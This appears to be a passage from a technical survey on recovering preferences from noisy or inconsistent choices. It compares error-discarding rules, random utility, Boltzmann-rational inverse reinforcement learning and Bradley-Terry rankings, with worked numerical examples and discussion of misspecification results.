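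Maximal separation applies the idea of discarding to stochastic models, but it sets aside a share of the data rather than particular choices. For example, 75% of people preferred £17 for certain to an even chance of £50 or nothing, as the best single ranking predicts. The Houtman-Maks rule would keep all those choices and discard the other 25%. Maximal separation keeps 51% of the choices from every menu, so the 49% it sets aside also includes choices that agree with the ranking. This is why the Houtman-Maks score for the same data is higher, at 66%. Nobody can use the 49% to identify which of the 87 people made an error.

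The measure is also sensitive to small samples. The figure of 0.51 is based on 44 of 87 people in a single pair and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A higher share does not necessarily mean a better model. The three stochastic models include the one-preference model as a special case, so they can never explain less than it. A random utility model that allowed every ranking would explain at least 78% of these data, and a model that allowed any choice probabilities would explain all of them.

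### Why passing is weak evidence about values

The person in the previous section who erred in 10% of comparisons would pass every test of random utility. A learner that treated the weights explaining their choices as real preferences would sometimes give the person C, their least favourite option, and count that as satisfying their preferences.

In *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, Banzhaf (2026) shows that this ambiguity is general in models that add a random term to each option's utility. Choices by someone with stable tastes who makes mistakes are indistinguishable from choices by someone who makes no mistakes but whose tastes shift. An analyst can make the random terms as small as the data allow, or assume a distribution for them, as standard models do.

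Banzhaf reanalysed a survey in which residents of the Southern Appalachian Mountains chose between programmes to restore streams, forests and bird populations. A standard logit model in which tastes differ between households needed random terms averaging about $75. When Banzhaf gave each household its own utility function and kept the random terms as small as possible, they averaged about $0.75, and 97% of observations needed none. The standard model's large random terms were therefore not necessary to explain the answers. However, Banzhaf's approach gave a less precise estimate of the average household's value for a set of improvements, placing it between $44 and $210, where the standard model put it at $49.

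Even if the changing preferences are real, they may not give a learner a coherent goal. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who tosses a coin before every statement to decide whether to speak as a firm Republican or as a socialist. A random utility model that gives each of these two preferences a weight of one half describes the politician perfectly, but most people would still call the politician inconsistent.

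Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore propose a stricter standard for individuals. On each menu, they treat an option as acceptable if the person chooses it at least a given fraction as often as the most popular option. They then check, for every possible fraction, whether a single preference could explain which options are acceptable, allowing for options the person can't compare. Some random utility models do as badly as possible by this standard. Every logit model does as well as possible, but so does someone who picks completely at random from every menu, because their choices look like those of a person who is indifferent between all the options.

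## Boltzmann-rational noise in inverse reinforcement learning

The logit model gives a person one fixed utility function and treats inconsistent choices as noise around it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call the same model Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person picks option x from menu M with probability

P(x, M) = exp(βu(x)) / Σ exp(βu(y)),

where u is the person's utility function and the sum covers every option y on the menu. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks better options. If β is zero, they pick every option equally often. As β grows, they come closer to always picking the best one. With two options, only the gap between the utilities matters:

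P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

| Utility gap | Picks A if β = 1 | Picks A if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

A learner usually infers the utilities by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. If someone picks A seven times and B three times, the best estimate of the gap between their utilities at β = 1 is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. No choice has zero probability, so the learner never has to discard a choice that contradicts the others, and including it only moves the estimated utilities closer together.

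The formula contains β and the utilities only as a product, so a utility gap of 3 at β = 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 1 at β = 3. For one person this doesn't matter, because changing β only changes the units of utility. But if one person picks A more often than another, a learner can't distinguish a stronger preference for A from more careful choosing.

### Error or taste

The Boltzmann-rational model is also a random utility model. Suppose before each choice, every option gets a score equal to βu(x) plus an independent random shock, and the person picks the option with the highest score. If the shocks follow a *Gumbel distribution*, the choice probabilities are exactly those in the formula above. A Gumbel shock is below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)), so its density is a bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

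We can prove this by imagining an alarm clock for each option, set to ring at time exp(−score), so that the alarm for the highest-scoring option rings first. With Gumbel shocks, the chance that an alarm rings in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has been waiting, and the alarm for option x rings at a rate of exp(βu(x)). The probability that it rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann formula.

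As with other random utility models, the choices can't show whether the shocks are errors or changing tastes, but the two interpretations have opposite implications for anyone trying to help. Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit on average and β is 1, so the person picks B 27% of the time. An assistant then starts always picking A for them. If the shocks are errors, the person gains 0.27 units per choice on average, because the assistant prevents mistakes that would each lose them 1 unit. If the shocks are tastes, the person loses 0.31 units per choice on average, or ln(1 + e⁻¹), because they can no longer have B when they would enjoy it more.

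### Errors that shrink as the stakes grow

In a Boltzmann-rational model, people make fewer errors when the gap in utility is larger, so how often they choose one option over another indicates how strongly they prefer it. If someone picks A over B 60% of the time and C over D 90% of the time, the utility gaps at β = 1 are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The learner infers that the person's preference for C over D is more than five times as strong as their preference for A over B. In a constant-error model, choice frequencies don't indicate the strength of a preference, because people err equally often whatever the size of the gap.

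This makes the Boltzmann-rational model more informative, but also riskier if the assumption is wrong. Suppose a person presses the wrong button in 5% of comparisons, whatever the options are. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a gap of ln(19), or about 2.9, between jam and honey, and the same gap between bread and a food to which the person has a dangerous allergy.

### Near-duplicates

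If we divide the probability of one option by that of another, the sum in the formula cancels out:

P(x, M) / P(y, M) = exp(β(u(x) − u(y))).

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the odds of choosing x over y don't depend on what other options are available. This is often unrealistic when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and then a blue bus is added that is otherwise identical to the red one. The commuter will probably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. But the model requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay equal, so it predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time.

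A learner that fits the model to the commuter's new choices makes a corresponding error about values. The commuter now drives 50% of the time and takes each bus 25% of the time, so the learner infers that the car is better than either bus by ln(2), or 0.69. If only one bus were available, the inferred gap would be zero. The commuter's tastes haven't changed, and a random utility model can describe them as a preference for the car on half the days and for either bus over the car on the other half. The mistake comes from assuming that each option has an independent shock, when the shocks for the two buses rise and fall together.

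The formula also requires the learner to know which options were available. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who showed that a wrong assumption about these options can sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward function.

### Sequences of actions

Most actions have consequences for later choices. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. In a Boltzmann-rational policy, the probability of action a in situation s is proportional to

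exp(βQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take that action and then continue. Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, for example, a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay.

Q depends on what the person will do afterwards, which researchers model differently. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines Q as the expected reward if all later choices are optimal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, and Evans and colleagues include the person's later errors in Q. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, people also gain something from varying their actions.

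Suppose a person can go left and receive a reward of 2, or go right and then choose between rewards of 2 and 1. Let β be 1, with no discounting.

| Assumption about the later choice | Value of going right | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| The person will take the better prize | 2.00 | 50% |
| The person will take the worse prize 27% of the time, by mistake | 1.73 | 43% |
| Maximum entropy: the person also values variation | 2.31 | 58% |

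The maximum-entropy value is ln(e² + e¹), which is 0.31 more than the value of the better prize. The person in the earlier example lost the same 0.31 when the assistant took over and the shocks reflected tastes. Nobody can tell errors from tastes by observing single choices, but the two interpretations predict different behaviour over sequences of choices. People who expect to make errors should avoid situations with tempting wrong options, while people whose tastes vary should seek out those with more options.

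The maximum-entropy model gives each whole path, or *trajectory*, a probability proportional to the exponential of β times its total reward. The example has three paths, with rewards of 2, 2 and 1, so their probabilities are 42%, 42% and 16%. One of the paths with reward 2 and the path with reward 1 go right, which gives the 58% in the table. The model is called maximum-entropy because it is the most random of all the ways of behaving that earn the same average reward.

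People control their actions but not the chance events that affect the outcome. *Maximum causal entropy*, a later version by Ziebart (2010), therefore counts only the randomness in the person's own actions. The person maximises expected reward plus a weight, α, times the entropy (a standard measure of randomness) of their actions. For a single choice, this is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1/α. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes maximum entropy and Boltzmann rationality as equivalent. They are equivalent for single choices, but once choices have consequences, the equivalence depends on how Q is defined, as the table shows.

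Near-duplicates cause more trouble when the model applies to whole paths. Suppose someone can walk to a shop by a road or by any of nine equally good paths through a park. If they like the road as much as each path, the maximum-entropy model predicts that they take the road only 10% of the time. If they actually take it half the time, the learner infers that the road is better than each path by ln(9), or about 2.2. A learner that assumes later choices are optimal would compare the road with only the best park path and infer that the two are equally good.

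### How wrong the model can be

The main alternative in early work was to assume that people always act optimally, as Ng and Russell did in 2000. Under that assumption, a single mistake rules out the true reward function, because the learner has to conclude that the mistaken action was at least as good as every other.

Optimal behaviour can also be less informative than Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Suppose a learner knows that A is better than B but not whether the gap is 1 or 2. An optimal person picks A every time in either case. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so the learner can work out the gap from enough repeated choices. Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of possible reward functions, there is a two-action problem in which optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function and Boltzmann-rational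 behaviour identifies it completely.

Real people follow neither model exactly. Skalse and Abate therefore asked how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the learner infers the wrong reward function. They assume that the learner knows the person's entire policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed model. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

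| Assumed model | What it tolerates if only the optimal policies must be right | What it tolerates if the ordering of all policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | no misspecification | fails even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | any behaviour in which the best actions are the most probable in every situation | a wrong β, and nothing else |
| Maximum causal entropy | some misspecification, with no simple description | a wrong α, and nothing else |

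The results for Boltzmann rationality follow from how the learner works backwards from behaviour. It takes the logarithm of each action's probability and interprets the differences as differences in Q. The most frequent action in each situation therefore always gets the highest inferred Q. If that action really is the best one everywhere, the learner finds the right optimal policy, however odd the person's errors are. (The theorem also requires every action to have some chance of occurring.)

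To rank all policies correctly, the learner also needs the relative sizes of the differences to be right. A wrong β scales every difference by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. This holds only if a single β applies to all of the person's choices. If someone chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly in the evening, the learner would conclude that the evening choices matter less to them.

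Suppose a person values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and errs equally often whatever is at stake, so they pick A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. At β = 1, the learner infers that A is better than both B and C by ln(8), or about 2.1, and that B and C are equally good. It identifies the best option correctly, but if A runs out, it will offer C as readily as B. It would also choose an even chance of A or C over a certain B, which gives the person 5 units on average instead of 9.

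These theorems are a good argument for Boltzmann rationality as a default. A learner often knows little about how someone errs, except that they usually choose the best action. If the learner only needs to identify that action, it can assume Boltzmann rationality, set β to any convenient value and use all the data. Boltzmann rationality also has a practical advantage. Hong and colleagues note that maximum-entropy methods can handle much larger problems than methods that calculate a probability for every possible reward function.

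However, the guarantee holds only if the best action is the most common one in every situation. People with a systematic bias may usually take the wrong action in some situations, and more data will then make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. The guarantee also covers only the setting in which the learner observed the person. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies in a setting where actions have different consequences.

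### Small mistakes with large effects

Under the 2023 theorems, an inferred reward function is either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If a learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, its error stays below a given size exactly when the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward function.

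Many mild departures do not satisfy this condition. Skalse and Abate prove that the error can reach 0.5, which they consider very large, if the learner is even slightly wrong about either the discount factor or what each action leads to. Both results also apply to optimality and maximum causal entropy.

Some rewards cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. For example, a person might receive a reward of 900 on entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 on leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty counts as 900 on entry, so a visit is worth nothing. A learner that assumes 0.90 cannot infer whether the person's reward function includes these amounts, because they would not affect behaviour. If the true factor is 0.89, the penalty counts as only 890, so each visit is worth 10. Larger amounts in the same ratio could make a visit worth more than everything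 else the person cares about.

Few people have preferences like this, and the theorem concerns the worst case. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner might avoid the problem by considering fewer reward functions, as long as the true one is still among them.

They also prove that small changes in the observed policy can cause very large errors under every behaviour model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward function. For example, if β is 1, a person who values A above B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and a person who values B above A by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time. These preferences are exact opposites, so the distance between them is 1, but telling them apart by frequency would take about 150,000 choices. The error does little harm in this case, because someone who is nearly indifferent loses little if the learner gets their preference wrong.

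### Experiments with biased people

Researchers can use simulations to measure how much harm a wrong model does in less extreme cases, because they know the true reward function. Early experiments tested whether a learner could do better by modelling a bias explicitly.

In the donut example from the first section, Evans and colleagues added *hyperbolic discounting* to a Boltzmann-rational model. The model divides a reward after a delay of d by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly the person discounts. If k is 1 and we measure the delay in days, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days, so the person will change their mind as the date approaches. Someone who doesn't foresee this may set out for the vegetarian cafe but stop at a donut store on the way.

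Evans and colleagues also showed the three meals to 50 people, and 54% thought the diner preferred the cafe. This is close to the 59% probability from their model, but with a margin of error of 7 percentage points it is also compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the diner liked the cafe, then rated possible explanations for a visit to the donut store, and they rated temptation highest. People's agreement with the model is only indirect evidence that the model finds the right preferences, and Evans and colleagues called for better standards of comparison.

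Chan and colleagues simulated people with a wider range of biases, such as overestimating their control over events, being too optimistic or pessimistic, and planning only a few steps ahead. The researchers generated 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 actions, then assigned a probability to each of 64 possible reward functions.

When the learner knew the person's bias exactly and had enough data, some degree of bias made the reward function easier to infer than optimal behaviour did, for every type of bias except one. The exception was modelled on prospect theory, an account of how people perceive gains and losses. When the learner instead assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities.

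For example, one small grid had icy squares, holes with a 10-point penalty, and two squares with rewards between 0 and 4. A short-sighted agent, which planned at most four steps ahead, walked to the nearer reward because the farther one was beyond its horizon. The learner assumed that the agent had considered both, so it inferred that the nearer reward could not be much smaller than the farther one, although the agent's behaviour contained no information about the farther reward.

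In a driving simulation, short-sightedness made preferences easier to infer when the learner's model accounted for it. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever speed they preferred. Some drivers with shorter horizons swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The table converts the paper's average scores into the probability that the learner typically assigned to the true preference, out of four possibilities.

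| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability of the true preference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

With seven steps, watching the driver was no better than guessing.

Approximate models of bias also helped, which may be the more useful result, since nobody has an exact model of a real person's biases. In many of the random environments, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that knew the person was short-sighted but modeled this in the wrong way, as heavy discounting instead of planning only a limited number of steps ahead, or the reverse, also did better.

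### Whether better models lead to better inferences

Hong and colleagues asked more generally whether inferred rewards improve as researchers keep improving the behaviour model. Their first theorem shows that they need not, because a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose the learner has seen someone set a dial to a particular position. The constructed person behaves as the model predicts unless their reward function has a certain extreme value, in which case they are far more likely to set the dial within a tiny interval around that position. The interval is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes, but the extreme value becomes the best explanation of the data. A real person is very unlikely to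 have a bias that matches the learner's data so precisely.

Hong and colleagues then prove a more encouraging result. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, for both the person and the model. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the person's policy and the model's,

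where c measures how strongly the curve bends. The difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

Hong and colleagues show that when a person discounts the future more than the learner assumes, the difference between the policies is at most proportional to the difference in discount factors. Skalse and Abate's theorem says that any such difference can be disastrous. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward function, which rules out payments like those in the room example. Whether a slightly wrong discount factor matters therefore depends largely on how many reward functions the learner considers.

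The bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows the policies to differ by about 9. By the same measure, a policy that always picks the same action differs from one that picks at random by only 1.6. The evidence that small mistakes do little harm therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

In three small grids, Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted people and people who underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction. The learner had to infer the value of reaching a goal. Its error grew with the difference between the person's behaviour and the learner's model of that person, but less than proportionally. The same happened in a spacecraft-landing game where the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad.

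Hong and colleagues also collected landings by ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the players and mixed its behaviour with near-optimal play in different proportions, to represent increasingly accurate models of the players. As the models improved, the error in the inferred position fell. There was no sign that a small mistake in the model caused a large one in the reward.

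This is useful evidence because the experimenters had set the position of the pad and could check the answer, but the game had only one unknown number. The program also imitated the ten players' pooled behaviour, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work for any one of them. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by squared distance. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any preference, while reversing the signs of very small rewards reverses every preference but produces a small distance.

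### Newer models of planning

Recent work has put more effort into modelling how people plan. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention, then fitted a standard model with adjustable rewards, β, discount factor and a separate rate of random choice. Even with the best combination of settings, the model drove much more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Adjusting the rewards and several kinds of noise therefore did not make up for leaving out the attention limit, at least in this scenario, which the researchers had selected to demonstrate the problem.

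*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 52 participants who crossed a simulated road with traffic and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. A standard maximum-entropy method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. The new method trains several policies that share one reward function but differ in how many steps of reward they add up directly before using a learned estimate for the rest. A second program then works out how much weight each policy should have in each situation.

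The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a participant's next action in episodes that the researchers had held back from training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy | 55% | 63% |
| One limited planning depth | 61% | 65% |
| Planning depth varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Copying behaviour without inferring a reward function | 69% | 79% |

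Most of the improvement in the road-crossing task came from limiting how far ahead people were assumed to plan, while in the overtaking task it came mainly from letting the planning depth vary. Kim and colleagues also cite Barnes and colleagues' (2024) work on Google Maps, in which a model that planned ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon.

The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. Their correlation with the rewards from the standard method was about 0.75 for crossing the road and 0.86 for overtaking. Retraining the standard method from a different random start produced rewards that correlated with its original ones at about 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 for overtaking. In the overtaking task, replacing the model of planning therefore changed the rewards no more than retraining the standard method did.

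This could mean that the standard assumption did little harm to the inferred rewards, which would support using it as a default. But both methods might have made the same mistake, and nobody could check because the participants' true reward functions were unknown. Predictive accuracy can't show which explanation is right either, because the program that copied behaviour made the most accurate predictions in both tasks without inferring a reward function.

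## How the same choices yield different values under each assumption

Suppose one person compares each pair of A, B and C 100 times, with these results:

| Pair | Choices |
|---|---|
| A and B | A 55, B 45 |
| A and C | A 55, C 45 |
| B and C | B 95, C 5 |

A might be a week by the sea, and B and C might be weeks in the same mountain village, with B at the better hotel. The person almost always picks the better hotel but chooses the sea about as often as the mountains.

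The Houtman-Maks rule chooses the ranking that discards the fewest choices:

| Ranking | Choices discarded |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | **95** |
| B, A, C | 105 |
| B, C, A | 115 |
| A, C, B | 185 |
| C, A, B | 195 |
| C, B, A | 205 |

The analyst concludes that the person likes the sea best and made 95 errors. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality ranks B first. In a random utility model, A is the favourite about half the time and usually the worst option otherwise.

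### The error model behind discarding

For choices between two options, discarding errors is the maximum-likelihood method for the constant-error model, so it finds the ranking that makes the data most probable under that model. Discarding therefore corresponds to a specific assumption about how errors arise, even though the analyst only counts them.

To prove this, suppose the person has one true ranking and picks the worse option with probability ε in every comparison, where ε is below one half. If a ranking requires discarding d of the N choices, the probability of the data under that ranking is

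εᵈ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ = (1 − ε)ᴺ × (ε / (1 − ε))ᵈ.

The last fraction is less than 1, so each additional discarded choice makes the data less probable. The most probable ranking is therefore the one with the fewest discards, whatever ε is. The best estimate of ε is then d/N, which is 95/300 = 32% in the example.

The idea goes back to Condorcet, who in 1785 modelled voters as all equally likely to judge any comparison correctly. Kemeny proposed in 1959 that a group should adopt the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements, and Young showed in 1988 that Condorcet's reasoning leads to this ranking.

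On longer menus, the result depends on how people pick among the wrong options. Apesteguia and Ballester describe two possibilities. In the first, a person who misses the best option is equally likely to pick any of the others. A particular wrong choice is less probable on a long menu than on a short one, so it should count more heavily against a ranking. Minimizing the number of discarded choices therefore gives the maximum-likelihood ranking only if all menus have the same length. In the second, a person who misses the best option considers the second best, may miss that too, and so on. Each better option they pass over multiplies the probability of the choice by ε, so the maximum-likelihood ranking is close to the one with the fewest swaps.

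Discarding inconsistent choices can make the analyst overconfident if the error rate isn't constant. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C differ by only ten discarded choices, but the constant-error model makes the data about 1,000 times as probable under the first, even if each ranking has its own best-fitting error rate. This happens because the model applies one error rate to all three pairs. If B were better than A, the model would predict that B wins about 65 of their 100 comparisons, but B won only 45. Taken alone, the 55 choices of A over B are weak evidence that A is better, because someone tossing a coin would pick A at least that often 18% of the time. The constant rate also clearly fails to describe this person, since it predicts that they would pick C over B about 32 times, and they did so five times.

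Discarding inconsistent choices also tends to underestimate how often people make errors. The true ranking is among those the analyst considers, so the rule never discards more choices than the person got wrong, and it often discards fewer. Suppose someone compares each of three pairs once and errs 10% of the time. Their choices form a cycle in only 9% of cases, and the analyst then discards one of the three, which averages to 3% of all choices, less than a third of the true error rate.

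*Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data* (Dembo, 2019) shows that the Houtman-Maks index has this bias when each choice is either the person's true choice or, with a fixed probability, a random error. Dembo instead estimates the error rate from the pattern of contradictions between pairs of choices. For 47 of the subjects in Choi and colleagues' experiment, the middle half of the estimated error rates lay between 5% and 14.5%.

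### Why Boltzmann rationality puts B first

For choices between two options, the Boltzmann-rational model is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If we set β to 1 and the utility of A to 0, the utilities that best fit the 300 choices are about 0.44 for B and −0.89 for C. The table compares the predictions of the constant-error and Bradley-Terry models with the data.

| Choice | Observed | Constant error | Bradley-Terry |
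|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 68% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 68% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 68% | 79% |

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the person will pick B over A 61% of the time, although they did so only 45% of the time. The model gives each option a single utility, so when the person often picks B over C, B's utility rises, and so does the predicted rate of picking B over A.

In fact, if every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model always ranks options by their total number of wins. To see why, consider what happens to the log of the likelihood when we raise the utility of one option slightly. Each win adds 1 minus the predicted probability of that win, and each loss subtracts the predicted probability of a win. At the best estimate these changes must cancel, so for every option

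observed wins = predicted wins.

If one option has a higher utility than another, the model predicts that it will win more than half of their direct comparisons and win more often against any third option. It therefore has more predicted wins, and so more observed wins. In the example, B has 140 wins, A has 110 and C has 50.

Ranking by total wins is called the *Borda count*, after the French mathematician who proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century. In its usual form, voters rank the candidates, and each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower.

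This makes the inferred preference between A and B depend on C. If the analyst had never asked about C, the Bradley-Terry model would have put A above B by ln(55/45), or 0.20. The ranking can also depend on how often the analyst asks each question. If the person compared A and B more often, with the same percentages and still 100 comparisons for each of the other two pairs, B would stay ahead until A and B had been compared 400 times. They would tie at 400, and A would lead above that. A program that asks extra questions about close pairs could therefore change the ranking even if the person's choice percentages stayed the same.

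Discarding doesn't have this problem here, because the majority choices form the ranking A, B, C. That ranking discards only the minority choices in each pair, and no ranking can discard fewer. This remains true however many times the person compares each pair. But the size of the majorities doesn't affect the ranking, so it would still be A, B, C if the person had picked B over C only 51 times.

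Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a much more cautious rule. As Apesteguia and Ballester explain, it ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In the 300 choices, the person picks each option over every other option at least five times, so this rule doesn't rank any of the options.

Caution of this kind can also produce strange rankings when the data are uneven. Suppose that, in a different record of 100 choices, the person picks A over B 49 times, B over C 49 times, B from all three once, and C over A once. Discarding errors gives the ranking A, B, C. The cautious rule puts B above C because the person never picked C when B was available. It also puts C above A, on the basis of a single choice, because the person never picked A when C was available.

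### When no choice is an error

A random utility model can reproduce all three percentages in the 300-choice example exactly. The weights are not unique, because the data contain no choices from the full menu, but the possible range is narrow:

| Option | Share of draws in which it is first | Share in which it is last |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50–55% | 40–45% |
| B | 40–45% | 0–5% |
| C | 0–5% | 50–55% |

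For example, the person could rank the options A, B, C on 55% of occasions, B, C, A on 40% and C, B, A on 5%. In any mix of rankings that fits the same choices, A is above B in 55% of draws, so it can't be first more often than that. If A is above B but not first, C must be above both. That happens in at most 5% of draws, because C is above B in only 5%, so A is first at least 50% of the time.

Liang's rule that penalizes every distinct choice the preferences allow gives a similar result. At λ = 0.1, which means that each allowed choice must account for at least ten observations, the rule selects the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A. Together they allow seven choices from menus of two or three options and leave five observations unexplained, for a total penalty of 7.5. The penalty would be 13.5 for a single ranking and 8 for a ranking together with its reverse. Adding the ranking B, A, C would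 not change the penalty because it allows no further choices, so we can't tell from the rule whether the person also has that preference.

The answer depends on the penalty. If each allowed choice had to account for 30 observations, the rule would select the rankings B, A, C and B, C, A, both of which put B first. This pair leaves 60 observations unexplained but allows only five choices. With a higher penalty, the rule returns to the single ranking A, B, C. As the penalty rises, the top option therefore changes from sometimes A to always B, and then to always A.

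### Two explanations with the same fit

An analyst could try to choose between the models by comparing how well they fit the recorded choices. The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to those choices. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| A coin toss for every choice | −207.9 |
| Constant error | −187.3 |
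| Bradley-Terry | −178.5 |
| Random utility | −157.5 |
| One preference, with a different error rate for each pair | −157.5 |

The Bradley-Terry model fits better than the constant-error model, but both fit badly. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, its log-likelihood would be more than about 2 below that of an exact fit in only 5% of samples. Here it is 21 below. Random utility fits exactly, so no model that gives each pair a fixed probability can fit better.

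The last model in the table fits equally well. In it, the person always prefers A to B and B to C, but finds comparisons with A difficult. They pick the worse option 45% of the time when A is an option and 5% of the time when it isn't. This is plausible for the holidays, because a beach and a mountain differ in many ways, while the two mountain holidays differ only in the hotel. The 45 choices of B over A are all mistakes in this model, whereas under random utility they reflect what the person wanted on those occasions.

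The 300 choices fit both explanations, but other data from the same three pairs could have ruled one out. A single preference with error rates below one half can fit any percentages unless the majority choices form a cycle. Random utility allows some cycles, but the percentages must satisfy the triangle inequality. The earlier example with majorities of 80%, 80% and 55% violated this inequality but would fit a single preference with unequal error rates.

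### What a menu of three would add

Offering A, B and C together would help to test the Bradley-Terry model. If its utilities also apply to the full menu, they lead to very different predictions from random utility:

| Option | Logit | Random utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 50–55% |
| B | 52% | 40–45% |
| C | 14% | 0–5% |

About 100 choices from this menu would usually be enough to tell the two models apart. If the analyst decided in favour of random utility whenever the person picked A at least 42 times, the chance of a wrong decision would be about 5% under either model.

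The new menu would be less useful for deciding whether the person has changing tastes or a single preference with difficult comparisons. Picking A much more than 55% of the time would violate regularity and rule out random utility, but a single preference would still be possible, for instance if the person thinks harder when there are more options. If they picked A between 50% and 55% of the time, both explanations would remain possible. The single-preference model makes no definite prediction for the full menu until the analyst adds an assumption about errors among three options.

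### When the methods agree on a ranking

Discarding inconsistent choices and fitting a Bradley-Terry model can produce the same ranking. They will if every pair appears equally often and any option that a majority prefers to another also does at least as well against every third option. The majority choices then form a ranking in which higher options have more wins. The 300 choices don't meet the second condition, because A beats B but does much worse against C than B does. If the person had picked A over C more than 85 times, both methods would have put A first.

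Choice probabilities from either a constant-error or a Bradley-Terry model always satisfy the condition. With enough data and balanced pairs, each method would therefore find the correct ranking even if the other method's model were true. They can get the ranking wrong when some comparisons are harder than others for reasons unrelated to the overall quality of the options.

Choosing the ranking that discards the fewest choices is maximum likelihood only if the error rate is constant, but it can recover the true ranking under much weaker assumptions. Suppose the person has one true ranking and picks the better option more than half the time in every pair, though the error rate may vary between pairs. A ranking that puts a pair in the right order discards only the errors in that pair, while one that puts it in the wrong order discards the correct choices, which are more numerous in the long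 run. The true ranking has every pair in the right order, so with enough repetitions it will discard the fewest choices.

Inferring a preference from the majority of a person's choices may take a lot of data. If the person prefers A to B but picks A only 55% of the time, a majority will favour A in about 82% of samples of 100 choices. To raise this to 95%, the analyst would need samples of about 270 choices.

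This argument relies on repeating each comparison, which isn't practical when the options are lotteries or bundles of goods that can vary continuously. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) extends it to a case where the analyst draws pairs at random and the person compares each pair only once. The analyst picks the permitted preference that contradicts the fewest choices, and this estimate converges to the true preference as the number of choices grows. The true preference doesn't have to be transitive. The error rate can vary in any way between pairs as long as it stays below one half, and the analyst doesn't need to know it.

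Here, similar pairs take the place of repetitions, so the preference can't be completely arbitrary. Chambers and colleagues require it to be continuous, meaning that small enough changes to the options don't alter a strict preference. They also exclude broad regions of indifference. If x is at least as good as y, there must be options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. The random pairs must cover the whole range of options and almost never leave the person exactly indifferent.

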